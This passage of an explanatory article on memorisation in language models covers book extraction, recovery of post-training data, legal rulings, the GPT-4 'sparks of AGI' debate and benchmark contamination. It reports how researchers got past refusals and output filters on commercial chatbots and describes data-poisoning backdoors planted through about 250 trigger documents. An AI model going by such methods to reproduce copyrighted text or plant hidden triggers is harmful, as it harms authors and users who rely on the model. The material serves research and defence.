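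Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of the same size. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

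As a check, the researchers ran the test on four books published after the Llama models' training data ended. They extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations, so lucky guesses cannot explain the high figures.

This method is impractical for pirating a book, because the prompts already contain half of its text. But Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

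Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers first had to get past safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly, which practically rules out coincidence. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows:

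| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models by risk. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. The researchers recovered more than 94% of four books, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: *Harry Potter* and *1984*, which are under copyright in the United States, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are not. They recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' knowledge cutoffs. Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised most of the thirteen books heavily, so the results are a poor guide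 to how much of an ordinary book could be recovered. The results also concern models from 2025, not their successors.

Tests that count only exact matches miss copies with trivial changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages exactly from the open model OLMo 2 32B, but 2.57% if they let a few tokens differ. For some passages, the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a near-copy was over 85%.

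Authors and publishers lose sales only if people use a model instead of buying the book, which seems unlikely at present. The most complete copy of *Harry Potter* cost about $120 to produce, and the $2.44 copy lacked nearly a quarter of the text. Cooper and colleagues note that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The legal risk to developers may be larger than the lost sales.

### A developer's own post-training data

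Memorisation can also expose a developer's own data. A good collection of worked problems and model answers for post-training is expensive to assemble and may give a company its lead over competitors. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered such data from OLMo 2. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version and searched its post-training set, which the developer has published, for the closest match to each.

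When they compared the texts character by character and required a similarity of 0.9, they found almost no memorisation. They then used a second model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, a vector of length 1. The similarity of two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i,$$

which is 1 if the vectors are identical. With a threshold of 0.95, they estimated that matching by meaning finds at least ten times as much memorised data as matching by characters. One generated arithmetic question, for example, had the same sum, correct answer and explanation as a training question but different wrong options. Its similarity was 0.70 by characters and 0.99 by meaning.

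A match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a match in wording, because a model that has learned a common type of question can write a similar one without having stored the original. Only a counterfactual comparison, between models trained with and without the original, would show whether it was memorised.

The distinction hardly matters to a competitor as long as the recovered data work for training. Barbero and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 recovered samples and compared it with a copy trained on the original set. Most scores were similar. The model trained on recovered data did better on school mathematics (78% against 74%), worse on competition mathematics (17% against 21%) and much worse on following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

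They also recovered questions word for word from a model trained by reinforcement learning. This was surprising, because such training rewards the model for its answers and does not directly teach it to reproduce the questions. The probability of some questions had nevertheless risen about a million-fold, from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the researchers could not explain how.

The method needs a kind of control over the input that users normally have only with open models, so it does not work directly on commercial chatbots. But companies often train a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. If the stronger model repeats its training data, the smaller one is partly training on that data too, even if no one intended it.

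### Planted documents

An attacker can also plant documents in the training data that teach the model a behaviour its developer did not intend, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase (a backdoor). This is called data poisoning. The attacker does not need access to the model, only a web page that the developer's scraper will collect. The attack harms people who later use the model or rely on its output.

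In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning larger models took about the same number of documents as poisoning smaller ones, even though those documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of its training tokens.

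A likely reason is that ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo the association. The result also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn from rarer examples. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and it is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for a far larger model or a subtler behaviour, such as writing code with a security flaw. It is also uncertain how much of the backdoor would survive extensive post-training.

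### What the courts have decided

A German court has held that a model which has memorised a work contains a copy of it. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won at the Munich Regional Court on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in reply to very simple requests, and the court considered them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court therefore concluded that the weights held the lyrics, without requiring GEMA to identify where.

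German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections for patterns, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorisation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court thought this so clear that it saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

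The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, in a case about six well-known songs. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the court held that songs memorised in models on German servers are infringing copies and that the provider, not the user, is liable for them. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music inexactly. This contradicted a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The Suno judgment was not final either, and the Court of Justice was due to rule in September 2026 on a Hungarian case that raises related questions.

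Pinsent Masons notes that some copyright experts deny that a model stores works at all. They argue that the information is scattered through the weights and that the model assembles a text only when prompted. The extraction results count against part of this argument, because if a few opening words are enough to obtain a 304-page novel, the rest must have come from the weights, however scattered it was. The experiments don't settle the legal question of whether the weights are therefore a "copy".

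American cases have depended mainly on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* held that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the authors in both cases had not shown that the model could output substantial parts of their books. The rulings therefore don't settle how a court would treat a model from which someone can recover most of a novel.

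Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports the first American appeal ruling on AI training and fair use. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, an AI startup that had used headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from the legal database Westlaw to develop a competing search tool.

Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should alarm generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of fair use. But Ross's tool was not generative, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes, and it served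 the same purpose as Westlaw, so the case is a weak guide to what an American court would decide about memorised books.

Cooper and colleagues argue that a model which has memorised much of a book could be a derivative work, the legal term for an adaptation. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order the model destroyed. Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed, because every download might count as distributing a copy. But memorisation varies between books, which makes it harder for authors to sue as a group, since each may have to show that the model memorised their own book.

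### What the defences leave open

Deduplication reduces memorisation without changing how the model trains, but it may do little for the most heavily repeated passages, as with T5. Removing a book also doesn't remove passages that are quoted elsewhere. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still complete parts of one of the 200 books, which were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that are widely available on the web. Deduplication also doesn't reliably catch planted documents, because they may have little in common except the trigger.

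Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one example. A training method $A$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes $S$,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without a certain email has a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting the phone number in that email. Training on the email can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus $\delta$.

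The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. For $k$ copies of the email, the factor grows to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which for ten copies is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Differential privacy therefore protects a private message much better than a bestseller that other sites quote, and it guarantees little against 250 planted documents. It also makes models less accurate. In 2025, Google used it to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

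Output filters are easier to add because they leave the model unchanged. A filter compares each reply with protected text and blocks close matches. Developers also train models to refuse requests for such text. Ahmed and colleagues got around a filter that was meant to stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from reciting copyrighted material. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but they found that starting from other chapters could produce further text, so the model had stored more of the book than it recited before refusing.

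A filter that looks for matching words can also miss the same content in a different style. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone keep the filter on. If the Munich rulings stand, filtering would not remove a developer's liability in Germany for the copy stored in the model's weights.

Filters also make it harder to find out what a model has memorised. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, no passage in its output was close enough to the original to count as extraction. Yet the two excerpts that Ahmed and colleagues published contained characters and plot elements from the book. Two excerpts cannot show how common this is, but they illustrate how a model can use a text without reciting it. Similarly, a model that refuses to recite a benchmark question, or whose filter blocks the wording, may still use the stored solution to answer it.

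## What was the "sparks of AGI" dispute about, and what part did memorisation play?

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed almost nothing about its training data. That month, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had worked with an early version of the model, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper described GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Critics replied that GPT-4 might be using solutions memorised from its training data, and that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was.

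The argument mixed the claims that GPT-4's answers were new, that it produced them by reasoning, and that its ability was general. Memorisation bears most directly on whether the answers were new. But a new answer can come from a shortcut, and a model can reason in one subject and fail in another.

### The unicorn and other invented tasks

Bubeck had the same worry at first. In a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, he recalled that the team always wondered whether the answers to their early questions, on mathematics and poetry, were on the internet. Benchmarks could not resolve this because GPT-4 might have been trained on them too. Google had put an identifying code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, so that developers could recognise the files and leave them out of training data, but GPT-4 had memorised the code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical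 Report* (2023), parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training set, so OpenAI excluded the benchmark from its results.

The Microsoft team therefore asked for things they thought nobody had made. Bubeck told GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in scientific papers. A TikZ drawing is a list of instructions, such as "draw an ellipse of this width at these coordinates", so the model had to choose the shapes and work out where to put them. The result was imperfect but had a horn, a tail and the other parts of a unicorn. Bubeck was sure there was no TikZ unicorn online, since hardly anyone would want one, and he concluded that GPT-4 had grasped the concept.

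Other tasks involved subjects that are rarely combined. The team asked for a proof, in rhyming verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a Socratic dialogue on the dangers of language models. A New York Times report, republished by Deccan Herald as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, described GPT-4 as combining knowledge of politics, physics, medicine, philosophy and other fields. The team also asked how to stack several objects, including a bottle and a nail. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes the end of the answer, which puts the nail on top because its sharp tip will stop it rolling off the bottle. Putting the smallest object last is sensible, but a sharp tip doesn't stop a nail from rolling.

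Bubeck also had a theory of why predicting the next token might produce reasoning. His group had trained one network only on systems of equations with three unknowns, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve only systems with three unknowns, but the second could also solve systems with four or five. Bubeck argued that varied data force a network to find principles that work across all of the data. He suggested that GPT-4's data were so varied that only intelligence could make sense of them. The experiment fits the evidence that varied training text can encourage models to learn general rules rather than store answers. But it was a small, controlled study, and Bubeck offered the extension to GPT-4 only as a reasonable hypothesis.

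### How new is an invented task?

In his reply, *The Sparks of AGI?*, written the day after the paper appeared, Marcus argued that nobody could seriously test Microsoft's claim while the training data were secret. He also cited a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun to include users' experiments in its training data. If so, a puzzle could no longer be treated as new once a user had typed it in.

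Outsiders could not confirm that the training data contained no TikZ unicorn, as Marcus said, but they could test GPT-4 on puzzles of their own, as long as they used each one before it could enter the training data. Repeating Microsoft's experiments was harder because the team had used a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI fine-tuned it to avoid harmful content. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, another printing of the New York Times report, says that Microsoft described the public version as less powerful. Microsoft could therefore attribute an outsider's poor unicorn to the fine-tuning.

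The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different problem in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. "Memorization is a spectrum," they wrote. Even if a model's training data don't include a given problem, they are so large that they almost always include something close to it, so the model can succeed with shallower reasoning. They were writing about professional exams, but the same holds for the unicorn. Even if the web has no TikZ unicorn, it may still contain TikZ horses, unicorns drawn in other code, and thousands of descriptions of what a unicorn looks like. Adding a horn to a memorised horse takes much less reasoning than composing an animal from a description.

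The surest way to show that a task is new would be to search the training data for it and for similar tasks. In 2023 only OpenAI could have done this, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no objective way to decide how similar two tasks can be before the second no longer counts as new.

A task's date is easier to check, but it can be misleading. The Microsoft team tested GPT-4 on 100 programming problems posted on the practice site LeetCode after 8 October 2022, which they assumed was after the model's pretraining. But many LeetCode problems begin as job interview questions, which candidates may have discussed online long before LeetCode published them.

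Choosing test prompts at random can also help rule out memorisation. With 200 theorems, 50 verse forms and 100 poets to imitate, there are 200 × 50 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible poems, and nobody has written more than a handful of them. If a model does well on randomly drawn combinations, stored copies cannot be the explanation. This is the best argument for GPT-4's defenders, because the model could combine subjects and styles on request, and most of the resulting text must have been new.

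But the parts of such a task may be very familiar. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is in countless textbooks, so a model that puts it into verse shows skill at writing verse rather than at proving theorems. The Microsoft team also chose their tasks by hand, so a few striking successes do not show how often the model succeeds. Ece Kamar, a researcher at the company, told the New York Times that the behaviours were "not always consistent".

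### Ten old problems and ten recent ones

The clearest evidence of memorisation came from programming contests. The website Codeforces has published contest problems since 2010, with a difficulty rating for each. In March 2023 a programmer named Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 of the easiest problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data included almost nothing from after September 2021, its knowledge cutoff.

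Suppose that date made no difference. GPT-4 solved ten of the twenty problems, and any ten would have been as likely as any other. The number of ways to choose ten problems from twenty is

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756,$$

and only one of these choices consists of the ten older problems. The probability of this result by luck is therefore 1/184,756, or about 0.0005%.

So the age of the problems, or something that goes with it, mattered. Memorisation could explain this, but recent problems might also be harder than old ones with the same rating, or written in a different style. Narayanan and Kapoor made these alternatives less likely by testing GPT-4 on easy problems from 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and contest problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also supplied a link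 to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access. This shows that it had memorised something about the contests, but not that it had memorised the solutions.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, took account of difficulty directly. They gave GPT-4 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and recorded the share $p$ of test cases that its program passed. They also counted mentions of each problem on GitHub, where programmers publish code, as a rough measure of how often its solution might have been in the training data. For each period they then fitted, in effect,

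$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \text{difficulty} + c \times \log(\text{GitHub mentions}).$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of passing. Before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the log of GitHub mentions multiplied these odds by 1.045, which would raise a pass rate of 50% to about 51%. After the cutoff, the multiplier was 1.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.986 to 1.014. The link disappeared after September 2021, but it should have continued if much-discussed problems were simply easier for GPT-4.

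The effect was much larger for Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. Each one-unit rise multiplied the odds by 1.478, and GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so puzzles from after the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues had asked it for the final number without a program, and for many of these puzzles the only realistic way to do that is to recall a stored answer.

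Some of Roberts and colleagues' results fit memorisation less well. GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of problems with many GitHub mentions. It also did better on easy Codeforces problems than on hard ones among those published after the training cutoff, for which it had few solutions to recall, so it had some real programming ability. Roberts and colleagues add that they cannot rule out a hidden factor that affected both the problems and the scores.

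Comparing programming languages gives another check on whether newer problems were just harder. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on tasks from before and after its own training cutoff. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the older tasks but only 32.8% of the newer ones in Java, and 35.8% and 21.6% in Scala. Its success rate stayed about the same in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less code online. If the newer tasks were harder, its scores should have fallen in all four languages. However, its OCaml and Haskell scores were already low on the older tasks, so they had less room to fall.

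Models do not always do worse on problems published after their training cutoff. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a case where a model did better on later programming problems. Comparing results from before and after the cutoff is therefore persuasive when, as with GPT-4, performance drops at the cutoff and other evidence also suggests memorisation.

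This criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because the company used ten recent contests. GPT-4 got a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of contestants. It solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests, but it performed at around 1300 in its best one, so it could solve some new problems. Later models did far better. *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (raoxj, 2024), a post on Codeforces, discusses the 2727 rating that OpenAI's o3 reportedly achieved, though the writer was unsure how to interpret it because OpenAI had given so few details of its method. GPT-4's score of 0 out of 10 is not a limit on language models in general.

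### Three strings of 50 characters

OpenAI had checked its exam questions for contamination. It removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, then picked three 50-character strings at random from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training data, it counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

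A small change to a question can defeat this check. For example, a test might ask, "Anna has 20 coins and Ben has four times as many. How many coins do Anna and Ben have together?" Without spaces and punctuation, the question has 74 characters, so it contains 25 different strings of 50 characters, each of which includes all or part of one of the names. If the training data contain the same question about Ruth and Tom, with its answer, no string will match, and OpenAI will count the question as clean even though the model can still give the stored answer, 100.

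Changing only a number is a less reliable way to hide a copy from the check. If the copy has 35 coins instead of 20, the changed digits appear in 9 of the 25 strings, and the other 16 still match. The check misses the copy only if all three random strings come from those 9, and the probability of that is $(9/25)^3$, or about 5%. In a question with numbers throughout, every string may contain a change. Methods that compare meaning instead of characters can catch such copies.

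OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. It nevertheless concluded that contamination had very little effect, because GPT-4 did about as well on the flagged questions as on the others. These are some of the multiple-choice results:

| Exam | Questions flagged | Score on flagged questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
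| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| AP World History | 27% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |

On the LSAT, GPT-4 did worse on the questions it had supposedly seen. This is some evidence that its high marks did not come from having seen exact copies of the questions. But the last column may include questions that GPT-4 had seen in reworded form, so the table does not reliably separate seen questions from unseen ones. OpenAI also matched only the text of the questions, not the answers, so a flagged question may have appeared online without its answer, and seeing it would then have helped little. The check covered exams and benchmarks, so it does not show whether the tasks Microsoft invented were new.

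### From a new answer to reasoning

Even if nobody had ever drawn a unicorn in TikZ, GPT-4 may have drawn one without reasoning. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a test of common sense in which a tree crashes through a roof and the model has to decide whether "it" in "get it repaired" means the tree or the roof. Texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a model can find the answer from word associations alone. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa, an earlier language model, nonsensical versions of such sentences that people could not be expected to answer. It chose correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was using a shortcut even though the sentences were new.

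Ananya also reports two experiments that included GPT-4. In one, Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked language models to multiply numbers and examined each intermediate step. The models did well with one- or two-digit numbers but got hardly any answers right with four or five digits. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the steps were wrong, which Dziri takes as a sign of memorisation. Her interpretation is reasonable for small products that appear often online, but the steps a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

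In the other experiment, researchers had GPT-4 add numbers in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 does the same. A model that had only memorised base-10 sums would answer 89. GPT-4 did better than chance in base 9, but far worse than in base 10. It could apparently apply the procedure to an unfamiliar case, though not reliably.

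Bubeck himself described a failure of this kind. The sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 comes to 588. Suppose you want to reach 609 by changing one digit. You have to try the digits in turn until you find that changing the 3 to a 6 works. On puzzles like this, GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and then justified it, because its mistake was now part of the text it was continuing. This is hard to reconcile with a strong claim about reasoning, although it doesn't show that GPT-4 never reasoned.

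Some evidence from reworded questions supported the defenders. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had changed some details of a business school exam question in a way that would not confuse a person, and GPT-3.5 got it wrong. A reader of AI Snake Oil tried the same prompt on GPT-4 and reported that it answered correctly every time. If GPT-4 had only been matching surface features of the question, Mitchell's changes should have misled it too. But this was a brief trial with one question, and Mitchell's version was already public.

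### General in what sense?

Bubeck accepted that GPT-4 was at most "lowercase" AGI. It could discuss almost any subject and use unfamiliar software tools from a description, but it remembered nothing from one session to the next and could not easily learn a new concept. He also argued that general intelligence need not handle every environment or act optimally, since people do neither. Marcus objected that a phrase like "early yet incomplete" could describe anything, even a pocket calculator.

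OpenAI's exam results support the claim of breadth, but they were very uneven. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where the substring check found no contamination, and got the top mark in several school subjects. But it got 2 out of 5 in English literature, and it came between the 6th and 12th percentiles on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, which would be unusual for a person who did so well in law.

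Exams also make a model's abilities look broader than they are, because they suit a model with a vast memory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Bubeck made a similar point about the mock programming job interviews that GPT-4 had passed easily. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember tomorrow what happened today, so they never test for it.

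### Bubeck and Bender in 2025

On 25 March 2025 Bubeck, who had since moved to OpenAI, debated the linguist Emily Bender on whether language models understand or only mimic their training data. In 2021 Bender and her coauthors had introduced the term "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) records both positions.

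Bender argued that a language model learns only the form of words, and that its output makes sense because readers interpret it. On this view, plausible text shows only how closely the system models its training data. She also said that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden.

If OpenAI published GPT-4's training data, researchers could largely determine whether a given answer was in it. But this would not resolve Bender's argument about meaning. If correct answers, even to new problems, show only how well a model fits its data, then no test on new problems could be evidence of understanding. Someone who accepts that argument does not need to show that GPT-4 memorised anything.

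Bubeck conceded that benchmarks do not show understanding, which he thought people could judge only by interacting with and probing a system. This was little change from 2023, when he had also dismissed benchmarks. He changed more in how he described understanding. In 2023 he had said of GPT-4, "It really understands what is a unicorn". Now he called understanding a continuum and "in the eye of the beholder", and said that the answer was "both parrot and spark", with the balance shifting. This claim is more modest but also harder to refute. The museum's account records no concession by Bender.

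In the 2023 interview, Bubeck proposed testing whether an AI system could prove a theorem that no human knew how to prove, which he thought would leave no ambiguity. GPT-4 could not do this, but AI systems have since done it. The test works only if nobody has already published a proof, and in 2025 Bubeck became involved in a dispute over whether that was true of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

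## How much can seeing the test raise a score?

OpenAI concluded that contamination had hardly affected GPT-4's exam results, but critics suspected otherwise. Either could be right, because the effect of a leak depends on how many questions leaked, how often the model trained on them and how well it would have done without seeing them. Outsiders cannot measure this in GPT-4, but they can add a test to the training data of their own model and compare its score with that of a model trained without it.

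### The share leaked and the room to improve

Suppose a share $c$ of a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data. The model scores $a$ on the questions it has not seen and $m$ on the ones it has. Its overall score is then

$$\text{observed score} = (1-c)\,a + c\,m.$$

If a fifth of the test leaked, and the model gets 50% of unseen questions and 95% of leaked ones right, it scores 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%. The leak adds 9 percentage points, which is $c(m-a)$. This assumes that the leaked questions are about as hard as the others. If the most widely copied questions are also the easiest, the model would have got more of them right anyway, so the leak adds fewer points.

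A strong model has less to gain. If it already gets 90% of unseen questions right, the same leak adds only 1 point. Since $m$ cannot exceed 100%, anyone who knows the leaked share can also work out the lowest score the model could have on unseen questions:

$$a \geq \frac{\text{observed score} - c}{1-c}.$$

If a fifth of the test leaked, an observed score of 90% implies a score of at least 87.5% on the unseen questions. A small leak therefore cannot explain most of a high score. If the whole test leaked, the observed score is $m$ and puts no lower limit on $a$.

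It is much more likely that some of a test leaks than that all of it does. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, give an example with a test of 10,000 problems, a trillion possible problems and a training set of 100 billion samples, each drawn at random from the possible problems. At least one test problem is then virtually certain to be in the training data. But the expected share of the test that appears there is only

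$$c = 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%,$$

and most of the leaked problems appear just once. Real training data are nothing like a random draw. As Srivastava and colleagues note, popular material has many copies, and a developer may deliberately collect the sources that contain it. A well-known test can therefore leak almost completely, while an obscure one may not leak at all.

### Training directly on the test

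The largest gains come from fine-tuning a model on the test itself. Srivastava and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its score rose from 83.2% to 99.1% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and from 52.4% to 97.8% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The whole test had leaked in both cases, so the gain was $m-a$. The gain was almost three times as large on MATH because the model had more room to improve there.

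A model that has trained on a test only a few times can still fail many of its questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, so the model still failed most of the problems despite training on each three times. On another contest, AMC 2023, both versions scored 77.5%.

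Training without test data can raise scores further, but it needs far more examples. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%. The contaminated version, fine-tuned on fewer than 14,000 examples in total, still beat it on two of the six benchmarks.

These experiments show how much a developer could gain by cheating, or by carelessly including a test in a small fine-tuning set. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a leak during pretraining, where a few copies of a question are scattered among billions or trillions of tokens of other text.

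### A few copies are enough for multiple choice

Bordt and colleagues trained several models from scratch, including the one described earlier that forgot its leaked questions. They took questions from seven benchmarks, mostly on common sense, school science and general knowledge. They added some of these to the training text, each 4, 12 or more times, and held back 10,000 others. The table gives the scores of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended as an efficient use of computing power.

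| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

With 144 copies of each leaked question, even the smallest model answered nearly all of those questions correctly. With four copies, scores on the leaked questions rose by 6 points for the smallest model and by more than 15 for the two largest, which fits the general finding that larger models memorise more. If only a fifth of the test had leaked, with four copies of each question, the largest model's overall score would have risen by about 3 points.

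A single copy has a small effect. Bordt and colleagues estimate that it could add up to 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model. They left single copies out of the main experiments because the differences in preliminary trials, often one or two points, were within the margin of error. *Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of models built for research on memorisation, reports gains from one copy on three benchmarks after 100 billion tokens of training. The models had stored particular questions without getting better at the task, since they mostly did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks and did worse on those from one benchmark, WinoGrande.

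So small a number of copies is enough because researchers often score multiple-choice tests without having the model write an answer. The scoring program calculates the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question, usually adjusted for length, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. A leak therefore only has to change which option ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of one in a billion and a wrong option two in a billion. If a leak triples the first figure, the model is scored as correct, although it would almost never produce that option unprompted.

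### Reciting a worked solution

A test like MATH requires the model to write out a solution, which may run to hundreds of tokens. To find out how leaks affect such tests, researchers in 2026 pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. They kept the total training text constant, so any difference came from the leak rather than extra training.

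Scores stayed close to zero up to about 10 copies and jumped at around 100. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model, about the same size as the largest of these, had gained 11 points from only four copies of multiple-choice questions. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that raising scores takes many more copies when the answer is a worked solution than when it is a choice between options.

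The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers. The models had memorised particular solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

One copy did have an effect that the scores did not show. During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. For a token to which the model gave probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as the computing power $C$ spent on training increases:

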